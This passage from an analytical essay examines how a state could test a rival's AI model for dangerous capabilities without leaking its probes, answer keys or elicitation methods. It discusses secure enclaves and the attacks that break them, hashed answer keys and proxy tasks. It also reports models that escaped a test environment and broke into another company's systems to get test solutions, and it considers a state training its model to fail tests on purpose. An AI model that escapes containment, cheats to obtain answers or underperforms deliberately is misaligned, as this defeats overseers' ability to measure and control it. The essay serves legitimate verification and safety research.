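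The joint statement of 5 December doesn't mention a pause. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, have restricted access to the findings and have tightened security around their most capable models. They also defend this kind of testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. In support, they cite *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published the day before the statement.

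Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution about disclosing discoveries, particularly when defenders need time to prepare, but opposes slowing down discovery itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in continued work on cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

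The disagreement depends largely on how a rival would get the results. If China's laboratories are likely to find the same weaknesses themselves, a pause delays defenders and keeps little secret. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for this, although both are American and have similar resources. If China would otherwise have to steal the results, a pause leaves it less to steal. The two sides would probably agree about sending a probe to a rival's server, because that discloses a weakness, and Goldwasser's case for continuing research does not justify disclosing one to an adversary before defenders are ready.

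### Elicitation as an asset

An elicitation method can be more useful to a rival than any single test question, because the rival can reuse it on every task its model performs. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that sharing these methods is particularly sensitive for this reason. They give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. The prompt became a useful technique for evaluators and is now part of the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

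Suppose a closed model completes 10 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks when the verifier simply asks, and 40 per cent with the verifier's best prompts and tools. An owner that copies those prompts from its log can then get the model to complete 40 per cent of the tasks without doing the research itself.

How much a state would lose this way is uncertain. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues rely on reasoning and one well-known example, and they don't measure how far shared methods have raised a rival's capabilities. The example also shows how quickly a good trick can become common knowledge. A large company that works on its own model every day may already know most of what a foreign verifier would try. The loss is greatest when the verifier's methods are specific to a dangerous field, where fewer people have looked for improvements.

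The paper also warns that a numerical score for a dangerous skill could guide someone trying to build a system that has it. Developers can improve a skill more easily when they can measure it, especially if the scoring is automatic. A rival that obtained the mock office network, or rebuilt it from the log, could run its model on the test thousands of times and train the model on the attempts that worked.

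Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues think sharing the software used to run evaluations probably avoids both problems. They mention Inspect, from the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Such a program can send questions and collect answers without containing any dangerous questions or secret prompts.

The paper also describes the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The rule limited what observers could see, but it also meant they never had to bring their best cameras. Similarly, the two sides of an AI test could agree on a set of published elicitation methods to use on closed models, and the verifier could save its private methods for open-weight models on its own machines. This would make the test weaker, so a low score would be only modest reassurance.

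### What American officials would not tell the Soviet Union

During the Cold War, the United States had a similar difficulty with missile telemetry, the data that a missile sends to the ground during a test flight. American analysts intercepted this data to judge whether new Soviet missiles stayed within agreed limits, but the Soviet Union encrypted some of it.

A complete ban on encryption would have let the United States avoid revealing which signals it used. William Beecher reported in the *Boston Globe* that officials considered one, and the American delegate Edward Rowny recalled the position in an interview for *Engineer Memoirs* as "No encryption, period." But SALT II, the arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 and the US Senate never ratified, prohibited only encryption that impeded verification. *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, a press article in the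 CIA's files, reports that American negotiators conceded this would be a "judgment call". To argue that a particular case broke the rule, the United States would have to explain which data it needed, which would give some idea of what it could intercept.

The Soviet Union tried to use compliance talks with the United States to learn the limits of American electronic collection. *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts* (Gertz, 1985) describes a secret 1984 American report on disputes at the Standing Consultative Commission in Geneva, where the two countries discussed compliance. When the Americans objected to encryption, a Soviet official asked them to specify what information they could not pick up. The Americans refused because the answer would have revealed those limits.

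That exchange came after the treaty was signed, and American officials had been less guarded during the negotiations. In December 1978 the US Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, was still trying to get the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to drop the claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification (Vance 1978, *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*). Soon afterwards he told Gromyko that a specific practice the Soviets had used on 29 July would impede verification, and Gromyko did not contradict him (Vance 1978, *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*). *Two Sticking Points of SALT* also mentions that the Americans tried hard, late in the talks, to describe what kind of encryption the treaty would forbid.

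The Americans would name an offending practice, which let a rival know that someone had noticed it, but they would not list what they couldn't intercept, because that would show the rival where it could act unseen. If a verifier accused a tested state of training its model to fail, the state would likewise ask how the verifier knew, and a full answer would show it how to cheat better next time.

### When a state wants to be seen to know

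One objection to all this secrecy is that a display of ability can deter. A state that believes its rival can catch it cheating has less reason to cheat. Suppose that training a model to fail is worth 1 to the tested state if it works and costs 3 if the verifier proves it, and let q be the chance of proof. Cheating pays on average only if

(1 − q) × 1 > q × 3

which means only if q is below 25 per cent. A verifier with a real chance of 40 per cent, facing a rival that puts it at 10, would gain by showing more of what it can do. If the rival already believes 40, a further display has no deterrent value. If the real figure is 10 and the rival believes 40, the verifier should keep quiet.

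A display of an ability also has to leave that ability intact. In Gertz's article, the intelligence expert Angelo Codevilla complained that the designers of American monitoring systems never asked what the Soviets would do once they learned something about those systems. An unpatched flaw makes a poor deterrent, since a rival that learns of it can fix it. The ability to find new flaws lasts longer, and a state can demonstrate it publicly, at a time it chooses, using flaws that already have fixes or ciphers that nobody uses. A secret probe is an unreliable way to send the same message, because the rival may not notice it or may take it for a bluff.

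The December statement on cryptography shows how an organisation can reveal that it knows something while hiding how it found out. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. But they said that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected and urged everyone to adopt them, so a reader can infer that the problem probably lies in the older cryptographic methods those standards will replace. As with PHP, knowing that there is something to find may speed up a rival's search.

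The companies accepted that risk to prompt defenders to act, not to deter anyone. They said they would finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. A government in the same position would want to reveal that it knows about a weakness if its own side needs the warning and can act on it before a rival catches up.

Sometimes a state wants a rival to use its knowledge. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues recount. Both countries gained from preventing an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information. Similarly, if a verifier found an equally simple way round the safeguards of a rival's model, one that any criminal could use, it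 would have good reason to tell the rival exactly how it bypassed them.

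## Dangerous technical content inside the probes

Probes are harder to share safely than information about nuclear locks, because a question about weapons, or the model's response to it, could help somebody do harm. The United States could explain the locks to the Soviet Union because knowing how they work doesn't help anyone build a bomb.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Three of the many types it lists matter for probes. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as a weapon blueprint. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared reader needs to cause harm. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to something already public, because a hint about the most potent methods shortens a malicious reader's search through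 countless possibilities.

### Questions, answer keys and responses

Applying Bostrom's hazard types to the parts of a probe is an inference, because he was not writing about AI tests. A short question mostly creates idea and attention hazards. A reader who sees a question about why one step in a production process tends to fail learns that an expert considers that step the main obstacle.

Troubleshooting questions can also contain dangerous data, because they give the model a realistic procedure to correct. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes 108 questions, each made by putting one error into a published laboratory procedure. If a verifier did the same with a secret weapons procedure, anyone who found the error would have the whole procedure.

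The answer key is mainly a data hazard, and it is valuable because it is reliable. Suppose a model answers an open-ended question 20 times and 6 of the answers would work. A novice can't tell which 6, and testing each one may take weeks in a laboratory, but a novice with the key could identify them in minutes. The key matters less as models improve, because if 19 of the 20 answers work, picking one at random is nearly as good. A program that grades answers automatically is also hazardous, even if it contains no answers, because its holder can keep submitting answers until one passes.

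A model's response can be more dangerous than the question. A one-line question may reveal only that a process has a difficult step, while a good response explains how to get past it. Krishna and colleagues report an evaluation in which outside specialists gave Amazon's Nova Premier model 120 biology prompts. It answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts had marked as ones it definitely should not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. The experts scored the answers rather than the prompts, so the evaluation doesn't measure how much danger the answers added, but accurate answers to those 44 prompts are clearly more dangerous than the prompts alone.

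A rival could have asked its own model the verifier's questions. The rival still gains by learning which questions to ask, and by seeing any elicitation methods that got past the model's refusals. The transcript may be worth much more to someone without such a model.

### Who gains from a leak

How much a recipient gains from leaked probes depends on what it can already do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington research institute, describes this in terms of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A ladder is the expertise, money, equipment and materials the actor can use to reach it. The guide says AI models can add missing rungs by supplying information or fixing mistakes. Leaked probes could also add rungs.

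One way to put this into numbers is to add up the expected harm over every possible recipient r:

hazard cost = Σ_r a_r × (q_r − p_r) × d_r

Here a_r is the chance that the content reaches the recipient, p_r is the recipient's chance of causing the harm without the content, q_r is the recipient's chance with it, and d_r is the damage if the recipient succeeds. The marginal uplift is q_r − p_r. The table applies this to getting a certain weapon, with invented figures.

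| Recipient | Chance the content arrives | Chance of getting the weapon without it | Chance with it | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested state with a mature weapons programme | 100% | 99% | 99.05% | 0.05 points |
| Weaker state with good civilian laboratories | 5% | 10% | 14% | 0.2 points |
| Small armed group | 2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.002 points |

On these figures, about four fifths of the added risk comes from the weaker state, although the content probably never reaches it. The content doubles the armed group's chance of success but adds very little risk, because that chance was so small to begin with. However, the table covers only the risk of getting a weapon, and a group may be much more likely than a state to use one. If the group were 100 times as likely as the weaker state to use a weapon once it had one, both would add equally to the risk of use.

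Moderately capable recipients may gain most. CSIS cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI may lower knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear facilities. An ordinary person with the same help would still have no enriched uranium. Cyberattacks need few physical materials, so a leaked attack can be useful to far less capable recipients. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *The WMDP Benchmark* that finding a flaw and writing an attack for an important target can take years, but much less skilled people can use the attack once someone has packaged it.

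A rival with a mature programme in one field may be a beginner in another. A nuclear power could learn something from a biology probe, for example, and the verifier may not know which fields its rival has neglected.

Onward leaks are hard to prevent because copies accumulate. Suppose five organisations hold a transcript, among them the company that runs the model, its government and the verifier, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it each year. The chance of at least one leak in ten years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. The model's owner might also train a later model on the logs, and that model's users could then get the content by asking for it.

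The model under test can also be a source of leaks. CSIS recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the test's solutions. A verifier that keeps its answer key on a connected computer has to protect the key from the model as well as from the rival.

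### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

There is little direct evidence on how much a beginner can achieve with technical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models plus the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no safety filters switched on.

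Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

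The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study also did not test the effect of leaked written content. Both groups could read anything online, but neither received a secret expert-written procedure or an answer key. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a checked key would presumably not contain these errors. But readers can't ask a document follow-up questions. Both groups also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into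 one continuous process.

The results suggest that written instructions alone would not help most beginners much. CSIS mentions another study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. Writing a good procedure is evidently much easier than carrying it out. But neither study shows what a trained team would gain. Help that multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 adds 2 percentage points to a 5 per cent chance and 20 to a 50 per cent chance, so the same help could be worth far more to a weaker state's laboratory than to a novice.

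### How test builders limit the hazard

People who build tests for companies have already had to decide what they can safely write down. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024, is a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Most questions cover precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous knowledge they wanted to measure. Experts removed anything they considered sensitive, and two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers helped check the set against American export rules.

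This process removed 122 sensitive biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, so removing the sensitive questions seems to have made the public test only slightly less accurate. But a high score on the public set doesn't prove a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. A low score is better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

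Public questions can also become too easy. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open-weight models all scored between 78 and 86 per cent on the biology part of WMDP. They scored between 24 and 41 per cent on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a restricted set about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, on which human experts scored 22 per cent. The restricted test is clearly harder, but its margins of error, 6 to 8 points, are too wide to rank the lowest three models reliably.

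A test can be restricted without containing highly dangerous material. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the virology test as leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Meta classes it as private and dual-use, and puts tests that correspond directly to harmful agents, or to deliberate stand-ins for them, in a separate high-risk category. For one of those high-risk tests, experts chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones and wrote 60 full procedures for working with them, which became 400 questions. Someone who stole the questions would get procedures for low-risk organisms, but a list matching each organism to its dangerous counterpart would undo much of that protection. A verifier using such proxy tasks should therefore guard the list as carefully as an answer key.

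Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) present *ABC-Bench*, a test of whether AI agents can do practical biology work with software tools. One of their seven design principles is to measure skills that could help someone cause serious harm while minimising information hazards. Another is that tasks are particularly informative if they correspond to steps on a path to harm. These principles are in tension because fairly innocent tasks can add up to a dangerous path, as the mosaic theory suggests.

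Liu and colleagues acknowledge an attention hazard and withheld the prompt for one of their three tasks, which is about getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. They defend publishing the rest partly by saying that the tasks test abilities already documented in public literature. That defence doesn't cover the withheld task, because they also say that no published procedure exists for it. They had worded its prompt to hide its purpose, but three leading models still refused it every time. A rival's analysts would probably recognise the purpose of such a prompt too.

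### What developers saw of American nuclear tests

Nuclear weapons capability is harder to test with public material because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. OpenAI used no classified information when it evaluated its o1 model in 2024, and acknowledged that this limited what it could assess about certain steps in weapons development. It said a full evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy.

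Anthropic had begun working in April 2024 with that department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear arsenal. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency tested Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. Testing there presumably kept the agency's questions off the company's ordinary servers.

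After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators for distinguishing weapons work from harmless conversations about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the agency developed the list during those tests. Anthropic says the agency wrote it at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless.

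Anthropic also received example prompts, from which it generated hundreds of artificial ones. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic doesn't mention having access to the agency's classified questions, answer keys or transcripts. The limited information was still useful, since the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the artificial weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use, however, it wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news.

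An American verifier could give a rival a similar list, but even a carefully edited list shows what the agency's experts find worrying. The testing arrangement would be harder to copy. Unless its model were open-weight, a rival would have to send it into a secret American facility, where the rival could not stop the Americans from studying or copying it.

### American secrecy and export law

An American verifier that sent a weapons-related probe to China would have to consider several laws, though we can only infer how they would apply.

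The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A contractor who has never read classified information could therefore create some by writing a good enough question about bomb design. The act allows the United States to share such information with another country only under a formal agreement, and it makes some unauthorised disclosures a crime.

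Grading can also disclose secrets. The Department of Energy tells people with security clearances not to comment on whether a published claim about classified weapons information is accurate, because confirmation can help a reader more than the claim itself. A verifier that asks a harder question after each correct answer would similarly reveal which answers were right.

Export rules also cover information that is not classified. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations control technical data about weapons, and the US government's policy is to deny licences for sending such data to China. The Export Administration Regulations cover technology with both civilian and military uses, and add restrictions where the sender knows the recipient will use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Both sets of rules generally exempt published information, so a probe assembled from textbooks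 would probably be allowed. It is harder to tell whether a newly written expert question is exempt, because it may combine public facts in a selection that has not been published.

Both sets of rules exempt some end-to-end encrypted transfers, but not if the data is stored in China. A verifier that put encrypted questions into a secure enclave in Beijing would therefore still need a licence or another exemption, even if no Chinese official could read them.

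A government determined to run the test could deal with much of this through declassification, licences or exemptions for official work. It would also have to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids its members to help any state acquire biological weapons. Officials would probably approve probes built from public material fairly easily and spend months arguing over the rest.

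### Naming the Novichok nerve agents

Governments faced a similar choice over the Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union developed in secret from the 1970s. Two Russian chemists, Vil Mirzayanov and Lev Fedorov, revealed the programme in a Moscow newspaper in 1992. Russia prosecuted Mirzayanov for disclosing state secrets but later dropped the case.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so it covered Novichoks from the start. But its schedules, the lists of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection, left Novichoks out. Adding them would have meant describing their chemical structure in a public treaty.

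Mirzayanov published structures in a 2008 book. American diplomatic cables later released by WikiLeaks show that Washington told its diplomats not to start conversations about the book. The convention's scientific advisers wrote in a report for its 2013 review that they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

Keeping the agents off the schedules did not stop criminals from obtaining them. In 1995 a poison killed the Russian banker Ivan Kivelidi, and a scientist from a state laboratory later admitted selling the substance, reportedly a Novichok. The leak came from the weapons programme itself. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after handling a discarded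 bottle of the poison.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then proposed adding Novichoks to the schedules, and Russia made a separate proposal. The convention's members adopted changes based on both proposals in November 2019, the first time they had amended the schedules.

By then the structures had been in print for eleven years, and the Salisbury attack had drawn far more attention to the agents than a treaty annex could. Naming them added little hazard and brought them under the rules on declaration and inspection. It is harder to say whether governments should have acted sooner. Their silence may have discouraged some weaker states from looking into the agents, but nobody can know how many attempts it prevented.

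The schedules mostly describe the agents as broad chemical families and don't explain how to make them. A verifier and a tested state could likewise agree on a public list of dangerous capabilities, described just as broadly, while the verifier kept its questions and answer keys secret.

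## Hiding the probes while the test runs

A verifier can keep its questions secret until the day of the test, but it then has to give them to the model, which usually runs on the rival's machines. A secure enclave keeps the rival out of the machine while the questions are on it. Hashing replaces each answer in the key with a fingerprint, so people can check an answer without being able to read the key. Proxy tasks remove most of the danger from the questions themselves. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each method works.

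| Method | Verifier's fears | Verifier's abilities | Dangerous content | What still gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave, if the hardware holds | Hidden | Mostly hidden | Hidden | Length of the run and of the prompts; the agreed result |
| Hashed answer key | Exposed | Mostly exposed | Answers hidden, questions exposed | Any answer the rival can guess |
| Proxy task | Partly hidden | Partly hidden | Mostly removed | The subject of the questions, and often their purpose |

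### How an enclave proves what it is running

Before it sends anything, the verifier needs to know that the machine at the other end is a real enclave running the agreed software. Engineers call the procedure for proving this *attestation*. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a version for two parties who both have secrets. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
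2. As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control to it.
3. Each side sends the enclave a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The enclave puts this number in a report, along with the fingerprints and a temporary public key, and the chip signs the report.
4. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. It can work these out itself by building the software from its public source code.
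5. If everything matches, the tested state sends its model and the verifier sends its questions, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
6. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down. This destroys the key to its memory.

Approving the code is difficult because the code can be secret too. The owner's code for running the model reveals how the model is built, and the verifier's code may reveal its elicitation methods. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers but not sending a message over a network. Each side can then approve the other's code without reading all of it.

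If the verifier shares the score, the tested state learns a little about the test. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. But the tested state could influence what it learns by choosing which model to submit. If it submitted a model trained to answer only biology questions, the score would show roughly how much of the test was about biology. The verifier should therefore keep the score to itself while it is still using that mix of questions.

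### The Gemini test

Trask and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model whose weights Google keeps secret. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. The test ran in Google's cloud on one Nvidia H100, a graphics chip with its own enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

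In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an announcement by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, Trask and colleagues report that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. They give no scores and don't say how many prompts they used, but they showed that two organisations with real secrets could agree on the procedure and complete it.

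They also admit some gaps. Gemini's code relied partly on Google's own unpublished methods, and replacing these would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts kept to the list. Google publishes the source code and fingerprints of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy because the build needs private signing keys. AVERI therefore had to trust that the published fingerprint came from the published code. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation report.

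Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave protects its users unless the company running the machines colludes with the chip's manufacturer. In this test, Google ran the machines, owned the model and vouched for the report. That was probably good enough for AVERI, since Google had little to gain from stealing the prompts of a test it had helped to arrange. A government testing a rival's model could not assume that the company running the machines had so little to gain from stealing its prompts.

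The test was still a clear advance on an earlier trial, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran that trial using GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Both sides had to sign all the code, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. Beers and Toner (2025) add in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code. A verifier in the institute's position would have given away any elicitation methods written into that code.

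Enclaves also limit what a verifier can test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics chip, and had to compress a small Llama model to fit. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge exam, against 58.9 per cent for the full-precision version on an ordinary graphics chip, and ran about 100 times more slowly. The H100's enclave reduces speed by less than 5 per cent, according to Trask and colleagues, but the largest models need many chips working together, a setup those researchers leave for future work. A verifier that tests a smaller version instead may miss a danger in the full model.

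Elicitation is also harder in an enclave. Scher and Thiergart note that a good test may require training the model further or examining its internal workings, and that the two sides would have to agree in detail on which code and information to allow. An evaluator who had a new idea during the test would need the tested state's approval to try it.

### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a state, mainly citing a lack of real-world testing. Researchers have since done some of that testing, and enclaves did poorly.

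Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used second-hand equipment to build a device for under $1,000 that lets someone with physical access to a server steal the key behind its attestation reports. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack worked on Intel machines that counted as fully up to date, and it let the researchers pass Nvidia's checks while running programs with no protection. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the underlying weakness in current chips with an update. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their enclaves are supposed to stop.

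Other attacks need only control of the host computer's software. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered users' prompts from language models running inside TDX, Intel's enclave technology. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *OTRO* that the recovered prompts were over 90 per cent similar to the originals. The text leaks before it reaches the graphics chip, so a second enclave there doesn't help. The Gemini test used TDX with an H100. Nobody has reported an attack on it, but the company running the cloud has the control needed to carry one out. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation from one generation of AMD's server processors.

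Lee and colleagues rewrote the leaking step so that an observer can no longer tell which words it is processing, though the length of the prompt is still visible. The change adds no delay for prompts of ordinary size. Physical attacks are harder to prevent, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, thinks it is unrealistic for now to wait for robust hardware fixes. He proposes that the organisation holding a machine sign a certificate for that particular chip, so that users know it is in a well-guarded building. The proposal assumes that no attacker can gain physical access to the machines inside.

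Between rival states, such a certificate would mainly show who can cheat. Chinese engineers may be able to read an American verifier's questions if the machine is in China, and American engineers may be able to steal the model if it is in the United States. A neutral host country would need to keep out both sides' spies and its own. While the hardware remains weak, Scher and Thiergart suggest using inspectors or a data centre that both sides trust instead. If the flaws in existing chips cannot be repaired, they expect a secure replacement to take years.

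Running the test on several makes of chip would make the result harder to forge but the questions more likely to leak. Schnabl and colleagues note that if the same audit runs on different manufacturers' enclaves, people can choose which report to believe, but a single broken enclave leaks everything. If each of three makes had an independent 10 per cent chance of being broken, the chance that someone could forge all three reports would be 0.1 per cent, but the chance that the questions leak would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

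For now, an enclave on a rival's premises is good protection against a curious company and poor protection against a determined state.

### Hashed answer keys

A verifier that doesn't trust the hardware can at least protect its answers. A hash function turns text into a fingerprint that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. Websites store passwords this way. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) applies hashing to the answers to dangerous questions. Experts write questions and hash the answers. Other experts answer the same questions and hash their own answers. An organiser keeps the questions on which enough of the fingerprints match, and publishes them in plain text with the fingerprints of their answers. Anyone can then test a model by hashing its answers and looking for matches.

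This method does not hide what the verifier fears, because the questions are visible. The fingerprints also suggest that the verifier's experts know the answers. The method suits only short, exact answers, since changing one letter changes the whole fingerprint. It would work for the standard name of a chemical but not for an explanation of why a procedure fails.

The main weakness is that the rival can guess the answers. Bricman slows this down with a hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying 100,000 possible answers would then take 69 days on one core, but only 100 minutes on 1,000 cores, which any state can afford. The rival can also use a language model to rank the answers and try the most likely first. If the correct answer is among the model's top 100, a single core will find it in under two hours.

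Bricman acknowledges this but replies that the aim is only to make guessing require substantial resources, and that a model whose guesses include the right answer arguably had some of the knowledge already. But a person choosing among 100 plausible answers still gains a great deal from finding out which is correct.

He also worries that publishing the questions would create an attention hazard. He cites an article in *The Atlantic* about an al-Qaeda computer. A message on it said the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept worrying aloud about how easy they were to make. One partial remedy is to release the questions in encrypted batches, with the correct answers to each batch decrypting the next. A rival whose model failed the early questions would never see the later ones, but the early questions would attract even more attention.

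An owner who tests its own model this way can lie about the result, as Bricman says. A verifier would want to grade the responses itself, and it can then keep the answer key in its own country. Hashing is useful mainly when the grading has to happen on the rival's premises, for example in a building with no outside connection.

### Screening DNA orders against a hidden list

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar difficulty. They want to refuse orders for dangerous sequences, but a complete public list of those sequences would help people who want to misuse them, and customers don't want outsiders to read their orders. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, runs a free screening system that deals with both concerns.

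The supplier's software cuts an order into short stretches and converts each one into a number, x. It then picks a random number r and sends x^r to a group of servers that share a secret key, k:

x → x^r → x^(rk) → x^k

The servers receive only x^r, which looks like noise, and return x^(rk). The supplier's software removes r, which leaves x^k, and a database compares this with the same calculation for each dangerous sequence. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from these values to x or k. Testing a guess requires the servers' help, and the servers can cut off anyone who asks too often.

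This would repair the weakness in Hashmarks. If the verifier held k, the tested state could check an answer only by asking the verifier, and the verifier could allow only one try per question. A match would still reveal that the answer is right, just as a customer whose order is refused learns that something in it was on the list.

The same method can't hide the test questions. DNA screening only checks whether two strings match, which a computer can do without reading either of them, but a model has to process what a question means. Cryptographers can compute on encrypted text, but Lee and colleagues consider the available methods too slow for interactive use of language models, which is why companies turned to enclaves. Also, a DNA supplier is checking its customers and usually wants the screening to work, whereas in an AI test the party under suspicion runs the machine.

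### What harmless tasks can measure

Proxy tasks need no special hardware or cryptography. They remove most of the dangerous content, and they can hide some of the verifier's abilities, because a good proxy may come from a textbook. But they hide what the verifier fears only if the rival can't work out what each task stands for.

The drawback is that the proxy score may be a poor guide to the dangerous skill. The evidence from WMDP, the question set that Li and colleagues built, is mixed. Removing the sensitive questions doesn't seem to have made it much less accurate, but it barely distinguished four models that scored further apart on a harder virology test.

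A more serious problem for a verifier is that an owner can deliberately separate a model's dangerous skills from the harmless ones tested in their place. Li and colleagues trained a model to forget dangerous material, and its score on their biology questions fell from about 64 per cent to 31, where guessing would get 25. Its score on a general knowledge exam fell only from 58 to 57, so anyone using that exam as a proxy would have noticed almost no change. A state could presumably do the reverse and train a model on secret weapons data without much changing its performance on harmless tasks.

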